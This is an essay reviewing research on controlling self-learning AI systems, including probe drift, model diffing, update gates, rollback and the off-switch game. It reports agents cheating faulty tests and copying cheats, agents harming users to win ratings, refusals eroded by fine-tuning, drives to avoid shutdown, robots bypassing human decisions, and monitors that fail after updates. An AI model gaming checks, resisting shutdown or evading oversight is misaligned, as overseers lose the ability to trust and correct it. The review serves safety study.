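Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully control an advanced AI. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

He starts with the paradox of an order to disobey. A system breaks this order whether it obeys or not, so no system can obey every order. But no employee could obey this order either, and control in the sense of the four powers does not require a system to obey every order. The person who gave the order could still check the system's work, correct it and switch it off.

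Yampolskiy also sees a trade-off between control and safety. A car that does whatever its passenger orders is dangerous when the passenger is drunk or malicious. If the car does what it judges best, the passenger may be safe but is no longer in control. Arrangements in between guarantee neither safety nor control. This is a problem for anyone who treats control as a single quantity, but if control consists of four separate powers, a car can refuse to drive into a crowd and still let its passenger end the journey. Yampolskiy accepts that a compromise could be useful and carry limited risk, but he thinks even limited risk is too much when human survival is at stake.

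Yampolskiy's most rigorous argument comes from computer science. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This applies to safety, because some programs are safe and others are not. He also quotes a proof about harm by Alfonseca and colleagues. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so a perfect harm detector could determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

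Like Majumdar's theorem about standards of AGI, these theorems rule out only a single procedure that is right about every program. A procedure that sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible, and people can refuse to run any program it cannot clear. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will crash, yet Claude proved that the code behind 239 entry points does not crash under the stated conditions. Limits on input size and memory make the question decidable in principle for this code, but there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, too many to try. Engineers can also write software with a proof in mind. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of code have a machine-checked proof that they do what the specification requires for every input.

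Yampolskiy quotes this objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that people will design their AI systems, not receive them from outer space. In response, Yampolskiy notes that a leading AI conference draws about 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, he estimates, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first AGI, which leaves about a 91% chance that people will have to deal with an "arbitrary" AI.

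The estimate is weak because workshop attendance is a poor measure of who will build what, and a system whose designers neglected safety is still not a random program. More importantly, the estimate replaces a claim about what is impossible with a forecast of what people will neglect to do. The forecast partly fits current practice. Developers do not design large neural networks to be easy to verify, and nobody can specify good behavior for one in every situation. But the obstacles are opaque weights and missing specifications, and neither theorem shows that these are permanent.

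Yampolskiy adds that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. But people seldom need to predict a result to control it. Rocq could check the 180 million lines that Claude wrote, even though nobody could have predicted them.

### Bounded alignment and the best reply

*Bounded Alignment* also concludes that near-total control is out of reach, but bases its argument on a comparison with living creatures. Obedience, honesty and transparency make an agent safe, while autonomy, self-motivation, creativity and lifelong learning make it useful. The paper argues that even a robot waiter would need all four useful traits, because without them it would keep making bad choices or asking for instructions. But an agent that can devise its own plans can also plan to deceive or disobey, and years of learning may weaken the good behaviour it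 started with. The paper therefore advises people to expect no more of an AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

How much error that standard permits depends on the job. An arrivals system that handled 1,000 flights a day and behaved acceptably with 99.9% of them would mishandle one a day. People also supervise well-behaved humans and fence in trained animals, so the comparison is not an argument against outside controls.

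The best reply is that a system can be able to disobey without being inclined to. Air traffic controllers could refuse to leave their desks when a supervisor relieves them, but they don't. Corrigibility also requires much less than agreement on values. Nayebi (2026) presents it as an alternative to specifying everything people care about, because the system only has to remain open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes wrong. An arrivals system could rank flights differently from the controller and still let her decide.

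*Bounded Alignment* can answer that any general intelligence will have a drive to preserve itself, as animals do. That follows only if animals are the right model, and engineers have no obvious need to copy a drive that evolved to help animals survive. Soares and colleagues make an argument that is harder to dismiss, which is that a goal-directed system has a reason to avoid shutdown even without such a drive. The reply therefore shows that general intelligence and control are compatible, but not that anyone has built a system with both. An airport that installed a highly capable arrivals system today would need an off switch that works whether or not the system cooperates.

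## Explaining a system that keeps changing

An external off switch works no matter how much the arrivals system has learned, but an explanation method may stop working as the system changes. Suppose an engineer confirms in March that the reasons on the controller's screen are usually faithful, and the system then learns from traffic until June. The March explanations still hold for the March delays, but the engineer fitted and tested the method on the March network, so it may be wrong about the network in June.

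### How a reading tool goes out of date

A probe is one of the simplest tools for reading a network's activations. To build one, engineers record the activations for inputs with and without some property, such as fog, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. For example, a network might have two activations, which are (1, 0) in fog and (0, 0) in clear air. A probe with weights of 1 and 0 outputs 1 in fog and 0 in clear air, so the engineers count any output above 0.5 as fog.

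Further training can change which activations carry the information. If fog now produces (0, 1), the network still distinguishes fog from clear air, but the probe outputs 0 for both. If the direction that represents fog turns by only 30 degrees, fog produces (0.87, 0.5) and the probe outputs 0.87, which is still high enough to indicate fog. In real networks the values for the two conditions vary and partly overlap, so even a modest turn can cause errors. The probe's output doesn't reveal these errors.

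In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models and tested them, unchanged, after 12 kinds of update to the models. Duan defined a large drop as a fall of at least 0.05 in a probe's AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. Quantization, which stores the same weights less precisely, caused a large drop in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning caused one in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and made about one probe in seven unusable. Across all the updates, probes that detect personal data had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect requests a model should refuse.

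New probes fitted to the updated models recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Duan also found a repair that takes less work. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same prompts, fit a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and feed the result to the old probe. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. But it requires a saved copy of the old version, and a system that never stops learning would need the repair repeatedly.

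Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage. Fine-tuning turned the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. That test used the same prompt collection as Duan's most stable probes, which may explain part of the difference but not all of it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also used that collection and measured losses of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 on a small model after fine-tuning on refusals. An auditor therefore has to retest each probe after an update, even if a similar probe still worked.

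Feature dictionaries, such as those that sparse autoencoders produce, don't always work well after the model changes. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which a dictionary made for the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary made for the chat version. The same approach worked poorly on an early Gemma model. Engineers can refit an outdated dictionary, but *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) points out that refitting guarantees nothing about the individual features. A feature labelled "heavy aircraft" in March might need a different label in June, even if the whole dictionary still reproduces the activations well.

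How well an explanation tool works also depends on how much the model has learned since engineers built the tool. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied natural-language autoencoders to later versions of the models those tools were made for. The tools mostly kept working on lightly fine-tuned models, although their quality fell on the largest one. They were unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, whose developers had trained it further on more than 5.5 trillion words and word fragments. Years of self-learning could change a system as much as that training did.

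### Self-explanations that keep up with behaviour

A model's explanations of itself can also go out of date, because learning to give them changes its behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* notes that the model may then describe how it used to behave. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that under some conditions the model describes its current behaviour instead, even though all the explanations it was trained on described its old behaviour.

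The researchers worked mainly with the model Qwen3-8B and three tasks. In each task, they removed one known cue from the prompt and recorded whether the answer changed. In the first, the cue was a hint such as "Hint: A" on a multiple-choice question. In the second, the model judged who was at fault in stories from Reddit, and the cue was an instruction that framed the story as about someone other than the user. In the third, the model could refuse or comply with a request, and the cue was a description of the user, for example as a sex-education teacher.

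The researchers then trained the model to answer the question of how its response would change without the cue. Training minimised

L(M) = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

M₀ is the original model and M is the model being trained. The first term shrinks as M gives more probability to the recorded explanation e for the question q. The second term limits changes in M's behaviour by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far M's probabilities for each answer y to an ordinary prompt x have moved from M₀'s. The weight on this penalty, λ, was 1 in the main experiments.

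Even with this restraint, behaviour changed somewhat. A model might stop following a hint, for example:

| | Answer with hint | Answer without hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | The answer would change to B |
| Trained model | B | B | The answer would not change |

A model that had only memorised its training explanations would still predict a change to B. But where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for the hints, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for the refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. When they set λ to 0, the coupling vanished and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. In the hint task, behaviour matched the original in about 86% of cases with the restraint and 54% without it.

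To find out how accurate the training explanations had to be, the researchers rewrote them at every step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when at least 70% agreed. At 60% or less, the explanations became inaccurate about both the old and the new behaviour.

That threshold is probably not general. The researchers used five times their usual learning rate for this test because wrong explanations did little harm at the usual rate. They also trained Qwen on explanations of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of examples. Coupling still appeared, although Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. In another test, higher learning rates moved the model further from the behaviour its training explanations described, yet strengthened the coupling. Guo and colleagues treat this as evidence against their account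 and leave the full cause open.

The researchers also tested whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same activations. They took pairs of prompts that contained the same hint but led to different behaviour, and copied activations from one into the other, one position at a time. They then measured how far each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts correlated at 0.89 in the restrained model, 0.53 in the unrestrained one and 0.20 before any training. This suggests that the trained model uses much of the same internal information to answer and to explain. The evidence is weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, where the shifts were correlated only when the researchers copied in one direction.

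In the experiment closest to self-learning, the model trained on explanations of ordinary hint questions while also learning set answers to nonsense questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a certain crystal. It received no explanations for the nonsense questions. Afterwards it correctly explained how a hint affected its answer to 90.5% of them, and to 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen. A model without the nonsense training could predict these answers only at chance level. Explanations also continued to match the model's behaviour when the researchers added more realistic training data, including warm, empathetic replies that make a model more inclined to agree with users.

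These explanations are short answers about one known cue, and each model specialised in a single task. At the arrivals desk, someone would first have to suspect that the airline's name mattered and ask about it. The experiments do not show that a model could explain an afternoon of decisions about twenty aircraft, or identify a cause that nobody had mentioned. The restraint is also awkward for self-learning, because it keeps behaviour close to the original on the same task the model learns to explain. A system meant to change how it does that task might need new tests and explanations as it learns.

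### Notes that people can read

When a system stores what it learns in an external memory, an engineer can read the entries, but she still has to find out whether a given entry affects what the system does.

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) tested this by altering agents' memories, which were either full records of earlier attempts or short lessons drawn from those attempts. In one example, the researchers replaced advice about looking up exact names with lines such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion." Changing the lessons usually made little difference to how often agents succeeded. On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 with the original lessons and between 47 and 56 with altered ones. Altering the full records reduced success much more on most tasks.

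ReasoningBank stores only lessons. Agents using it did worse when the researchers removed the lessons, but hardly worse when they replaced them with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols. A lesson can therefore seem to help even when its content does not matter. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to vague lessons, models that attend more to the current task than to the lessons, and tasks the models could already do.

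The test measured success rates, and an agent can succeed equally often while making different decisions. A specific rule, such as a six-mile minimum, would probably also have more effect than general advice. But a note can be sensible without explaining what the system did. To check whether it does, the engineer can run the system with and without the note and compare its decisions.

A note that affects behaviour can still be hard to judge by reading it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that many updates that seem useful contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly. For example, a note to leave extra space behind one airline's planes might be right on one route but wasteful on all the others.

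The amount of text to read is also a problem. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores what it learns as changes to its own code, which developers can inspect alongside a permanent history of its work. The system has handled roughly 10,000 tasks and 5 million messages, which would take about 58 days to read at one message a second without a break. The code changes are much shorter, but a developer may need the messages to understand why the agent made them. By default, the automatic check tests only whether the new code builds, so somebody still has to judge whether the agent learned the right thing.

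### Explaining what changed between two versions

Explaining an output is different from explaining what a system has learned. Suppose the arrivals system delayed 5% of an airline's flights in March and 10% in June, and gave a faithful explanation for every delay. Someone who read the explanations one at a time could easily miss that the rate had doubled. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem of explaining what a model has learned as follows: given a model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question about how they differ, produce the correct answer.

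The simplest approach is to give both versions the same prompts and compare the responses. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way and found undocumented changes, including a rise in the share of responses containing tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. The method requires no access to the weights, but it finds only differences that the chosen prompts bring out. Goel and colleagues built models that mentioned a hidden topic, such as basketball, only after a secret code. When another model read their answers to 20 ordinary questions and guessed the topic, its guesses scored just 1.38 on a five-point scale.

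Other methods compare activations. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one feature dictionary to copies of a model saved during training and calculates

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

where ā_f(0) is the average activity of feature f at the start and ā_f(T) its average at the end. A positive result means that training strengthened the feature. The method treats the dictionary as a fixed ruler, so it can mislead if the dictionary has gone out of date, and it cannot show a new concept for which the dictionary has no entry.

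Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the old version's activations from the new version's and had a natural-language autoencoder describe the difference. With neutral prompts, this revealed the secret word that most of their test models had learned to conceal. The method worked less well on broad tendencies, such as giving risky financial advice, where its descriptions received an average grade of 2.67 out of 5. The best rival method, which combines several simpler ways of reading the same difference, scored 3.55, and an agent that could only question the two versions scored 1.80.

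An explanation can also start from the weight changes themselves. Goel and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights on 4,660 fine-tuned models whose hidden topics they knew. When they added these weights to a new fine-tuned model, it could describe its own change, and its answers scored 4.76 out of 5 without the secret code. But extra weights trained to describe one kind of change were essentially useless for another, such as summarising news that a model had learned.

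Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, attempted a more general version covering both facts and behaviours. Earlier tools readily produced false descriptions of updates that contained no information, so the researchers also trained their tool on empty and random updates, for which the right answer was that nothing had been learned. Given 100 attempts at each real update, the tool produced at least one correct description for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. Someone who did not already know the answer would have no way to tell which of the 100 descriptions were correct.

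For now, an engineer at the arrivals desk would probably learn more by keeping the March version and running the same thousand flights through both versions. The comparison would show the extra delays for one airline, as long as the sample included enough of that airline's flights.

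## Keeping control of a system that keeps learning

Running the same flights through the March and June versions of the arrivals system could also show that it has lost a safeguard. In March it refused an instruction that would have put two aircraft too close together, but in June it might comply. Developers train such refusals into a model before release, and later learning can undo them even if nobody has tried to teach the system anything harmful.

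### Harmless lessons that undo refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. Before and after this training, they sent the models harmful requests and had another model judge whether the answers were unsafe. One version of Llama with extra safety training gave no unsafe answers at first, but after training on 100 harmless examples, it gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of the requests. For every version with extra safety training, the rate rose from 0% to at least 59.6%.

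Other abilities declined less. The accuracy of a Llama model trained on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% after the same 100 examples. An engineer who checked only whether a system could still perform its task could therefore miss most of the damage.

The network still seemed to recognise harmful requests. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the retrained one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. Training on ten examples of refusals brought unsafe answers back to 0%. The damage was therefore easy to repair, but only after someone had noticed it. Both models are small, so the leading models may be more robust.

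Training a model on a narrow kind of bad example can weaken its refusals and, worse, make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues with discovering this second effect in 2025, in models fine-tuned on insecure code. They called it emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the model had apparently picked up the intention behind the examples as well as the code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

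### Bad habits from an agent's own notes

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on programming problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests without these notes but only 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

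An agent can learn unsafe behaviour from high ratings. In a simulation of customer service, researchers tested an agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

The researchers also wrote memories of past experiences and gave them to several leading models of 2025. In one case, where the memories favoured reassurance, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of 40 such cases, models including GPT-5 did what had earned good ratings before, even though it harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the test shows how much harm bad memories can do, but not how often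 an agent would form them by itself.

Models that retrained themselves on problems they had created lost their safe behaviour gradually. A monthly test of the arrivals system might catch such a decline in time, but a single misleading success could change the system's behaviour the day after a test.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can learn misconduct from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions prohibited agents from tailoring their code to the tests and required them to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it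 expected. 7% of agents working alone did so.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their code. Code was automatically labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained cheating code labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

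Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Catching the cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better when the cheat was unlabelled, with 20% of agents cheating after a warning, compared with 82% when the record marked the cheat as accepted.

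Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

None of these agents' weights changed, so whether they keep cheating depends on what information they carry forward from earlier work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%. A shared record where the cheat stays visible is the greater danger. If arrivals systems at several airports shared their notes, one accepted shortcut could spread to all of them. The evidence for this is indirect,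 because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### The self-evolution trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of learning agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from outside correction, and unchanging safety. They call this the "self-evolution trilemma" and conclude that a society that keeps evolving in isolation must lose its safety.

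Their proof starts with π*, an ideal distribution that gives every possible output the probability it would have if the agents met human safety standards perfectly. Θ_t is the state of all the agents after round t. In each round, the agents generate a set of data, D_(t+1), and training on it produces the next state. Isolation means that nothing else influences that state:

P(Θ_(t+1) | Θ_t, π*) = P(Θ_(t+1) | Θ_t)

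In other words, for anyone who already knows the agents' present state, knowing the human standard as well would not help to predict the next one. The states therefore form a Markov chain, in which each step depends on earlier ones only through the step just before it:

π* → Θ_0 → D_1 → Θ_1 → … → D_t → Θ_t

Human standards shape the starting state and have no influence after that. The mutual information I(π*; Θ_t) measures how much the agents' state reveals about the human standard. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, says that no step in such a chain can add information about its source:

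I(π*; Θ_(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

A photocopy of a photocopy is similar, since it cannot recover detail that the first copy lost.

Wang and colleagues then ran two closed systems built on the model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In the first, one agent set questions for another, and reinforcement learning updated both. In the second, agents talked to one another and stored summaries in a memory. The researchers tested each system with 50 harmful requests, using an attack designed to break refusals, and with 817 questions on which models often repeat falsehoods. In the reinforcement learning system, the attack succeeded increasingly often, and the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The memory system grew vulnerable to the attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply.

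### What the proof leaves open

The inequality rules out a gain in information, but it does not prove a loss, because the two sides can be equal. In a chain like this one, the exact loss in a round is

I(π*; Θ_t) − I(π*; Θ_(t+1)) = I(π*; Θ_t | Θ_(t+1))

The right side is the information about the human standard that the old state contains and the new state lacks. It is zero if the agents keep all the relevant information, for example by storing their safety rules in a file that learning never changes.

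Wang and colleagues add an argument about rare behaviour to get from "no gain" to a loss. If one output in 1,000 is a warning about a faulty sensor, and the agents generate 1,000 training examples per round, the chance that a round contains no such warning is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The researchers then assume that training makes a behaviour less likely when neither it nor anything close to it appears in the data.

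The claimed loss depends on this assumption, which is plausible because 100 examples without refusals were enough to undo refusals in the experiments with Llama and Qwen. But the assumption describes only some training methods, and agents could avoid the problem on their own by replaying stored examples of the rare warning.

A system could also keep all its information about human standards and still become dangerous. The retrained Llama model still had an internal signal for refusing, but it answered harmful requests anyway.

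The inequality no longer applies if the arrivals system learns from a controller's changes to its landing orders, because these corrections end its isolation by adding new information about human standards to the chain. The system can then improve, but it may not, because the corrections may be too few or mistaken. The experiments included no system that received outside correction, so we cannot tell from them whether isolation caused the decline. The trilemma is a good reason to keep correcting a system that learns, but it does not imply that a corrected system must become unsafe.

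### When a system would let people switch it off

Correction from outside is useful only if the system permits it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would do so. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take an action immediately, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

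If the human always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, because she stops only harmful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that a robot with no uncertainty has a reason to bypass a human who might make mistakes. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch.

A simple case shows how learning affects this. Suppose that an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that the human misjudges it with probability ε. If the robot acts at once, it can expect

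10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

If it waits, a good action goes ahead when the human judges correctly, and a bad one goes ahead when she makes a mistake:

10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε)

When p is above 0.5, acting is better than switching off. Waiting is better still only if ε is below 1 − p. The table shows what happens with a human who misjudges 20% of actions:

| Probability that the action is good (p) | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Highest error rate at which waiting is no worse |
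|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 0.1 |

As learning raises p from 0.6 to 0.9, the highest human error rate at which the robot should still defer falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If the human's error rate stays between those two values, the robot now does better by bypassing her, even though her judgment is no worse than before.

If the robot's estimate is right, people are also better off on average when it does so. But the estimate may be wrong. A robot that estimates p at 0.9 when it is really 0.6 will act at once and gain 2 on average, although waiting would have gained 4. Drift, a gradual change in behaviour that nobody chose, could cause such overconfidence. Designers cannot solve the problem by keeping the robot permanently uncertain, because a robot too uncertain about what people want is not much use to them. Hadfield-Menell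 and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The calculation assumes that the robot knows how often the human errs, that she misjudges good and bad actions equally often, and that there is only one decision. It also assumes that waiting carries no penalty. At the arrivals desk it does, and if the penalty were half a point, the tolerated error at p = 0.9 would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

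The most important assumption is that the robot wants what is best for the human. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, objects that this amounts to assuming away the conflict of interest that people worry about.

### Why an AI might hold itself back

Gans, an economist, makes a different argument for optimism that allows for such a conflict. He considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a standard example of a harmless-sounding goal that could lead a powerful machine to seize all the world's resources. He assumes the AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that to become powerful it needs one that specialises in gaining power.

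That successor would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use every resource to gain more power. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it would do better not to switch the successor on. It has the same control problem with its successor that people have with it. It would still switch on AIs that do research, because they could not take its resources. In this model, the paperclip AI stays weak and has to trade for what it needs.

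Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal. Learning after release looks more like that case, since a system can retrain itself or edit its notes without creating a separate rival. A long series of small updates might also never give it a clear point at which to refuse. The restraint also protects the AI's goal rather than people's interests, because an AI that refuses to create a successor with a different goal has the same reason to refuse when people try to change its own.

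### Testing updates before and after the system stores them

Since a system may not restrain itself, people can require each update to its memory or weights to pass a test like GUARD's. *DoppelVet* (2026) addresses harmful updates that the usual check cannot distinguish from safe ones. Its method constructs an alternative that looks the same to the check as the proposed update, runs both from the same starting point, and compares the results. Over ten generations of updates, the method reduced the share of runs with any decline in safety from 30.39% to 0.43%.

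Gates also block useful learning. In tests reported in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, safeguards cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%.

Even a good gate lets some harm accumulate. If the arrivals system proposed one harmful update a day and the gate missed 1% of them, about four would get through each year. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies gates that must keep the total risk bounded however long the system learns. It proves that, under the usual ways of limiting that risk, a gate that classifies updates from imperfect evidence must eventually reject almost every useful one. A gate that can verify updates avoids this limit, but verification requires a precise definition of safety.

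*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also proves that no gate can always reach a decision, accept every improvement and reject everything else, because a proposed update can make its own behaviour depend on the gate's decision. This limit does not apply if the gate considers only a finite list of proposals and judges them by a test of fixed length. Like the theorems that Yampolskiy cites, the result rules out only a perfect method, so an imperfect gate can still be useful.

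Retesting the whole system can catch problems the gate missed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends building tests from past failures and trying a new version on real traffic in stages. For example, the updated arrivals system could run beside the old one for a week without sending its proposals to the controller. Such testing slows learning, so the survey suggests stricter tests for systems that can do more harm. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure, and they may need to repeat them after every update.

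An update that was safe when the system stored it can become unsafe when the system uses it elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checking an update again when the system reuses it. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool for removing names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient.

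When a test shows that refusals have weakened, retraining does not always restore them. Ten examples were enough in the experiments with Llama and Qwen, but when Shao and colleagues gave further safety training to a model that had trained itself, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Telling agents to treat their memories as references instead of rules helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

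### Rollback and a fixed part

Engineers can also roll the system back to an earlier version. To do this, they need saved copies and a record of every update, so they can find out when a fault began. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which misleading tasks led an agent to store an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions of the agent inherited the instruction and still wrote insecure code after further learning on clean tasks.

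Deleting the original instruction may not be enough either. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the system may already have built skills or models that carry the instruction's effects.

Rollback discards good lessons along with bad ones. Suppose the arrivals system picked up a dangerous shortcut in May and learned the six-mile minimum in June. Restoring the April version would remove the shortcut but bring back the five-mile minimum, so staff would have to enter the six-mile minimum again before using the system.

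Keeping part of a system fixed while the rest learns limits how much can go wrong. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) allows an agent to change only named sections of its instructions, while its weights and the code that runs it stay fixed. At the arrivals desk, the short program that checks the spacing in each landing order could stay fixed in the same way.

The off switch, the update records and the gate also belong in the fixed part. Pu and colleagues warn that a system able to revise its own auditing or rollback could undermine people's oversight of later updates. Gong and colleagues add that if a system revises its evaluator using updates the evaluator has already approved, it may reinforce the evaluator's blind spots.

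Engineers can hold part of a network's activity fixed during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of activations shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training. When the researchers blocked this pattern throughout fine-tuning, broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7% to zero. Editing the weights afterwards did not remove the tendency, so the block has to be in place before fine-tuning starts.

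The drawback of a fixed part is that people have to keep it up to date. If a directive raises the minimum spacing to six miles and nobody changes the fixed program, it will keep approving landing orders with five-mile gaps.

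## Whether explanations give people control

People have to notice a fault before they can correct it, whether the fault is in a fixed program that approves five-mile gaps or a network that delays flights because of an airline's name. Many writers think people will notice faults through explanations. *Human-controllable AI* makes this case most fully, recommending that a system explain each decision as it makes it and that the explanation connect directly to the controls. For example, a self-driving car that brakes for a pedestrian should tell the person inside why it braked. The operator then understands the situation, intervenes if necessary, and gives feedback that improves the system, in a continuous cycle that the paper calls a "closed-loop control system".

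The argument is attractive because people often can't check an output against what they know unless they also see the reason for it. A controller who sees only a six-minute delay cannot tell whether it is a mistake, but she can if the screen gives fog as the reason and the sky is clear. In the paper's example, a judge who receives a recommendation for a heavy sentence cannot assess it without knowing whether it is based on the crime or on earlier convictions.

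For the loop to work, explanations have to help people make better decisions, and engineers who understand how a network works internally have to be able to change what it does. The explanations also have to remain accurate once people start acting on them.

### How explanations affect people's decisions

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a good result as one where people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. An explanation that only makes people accept more advice, whether correct or incorrect, reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

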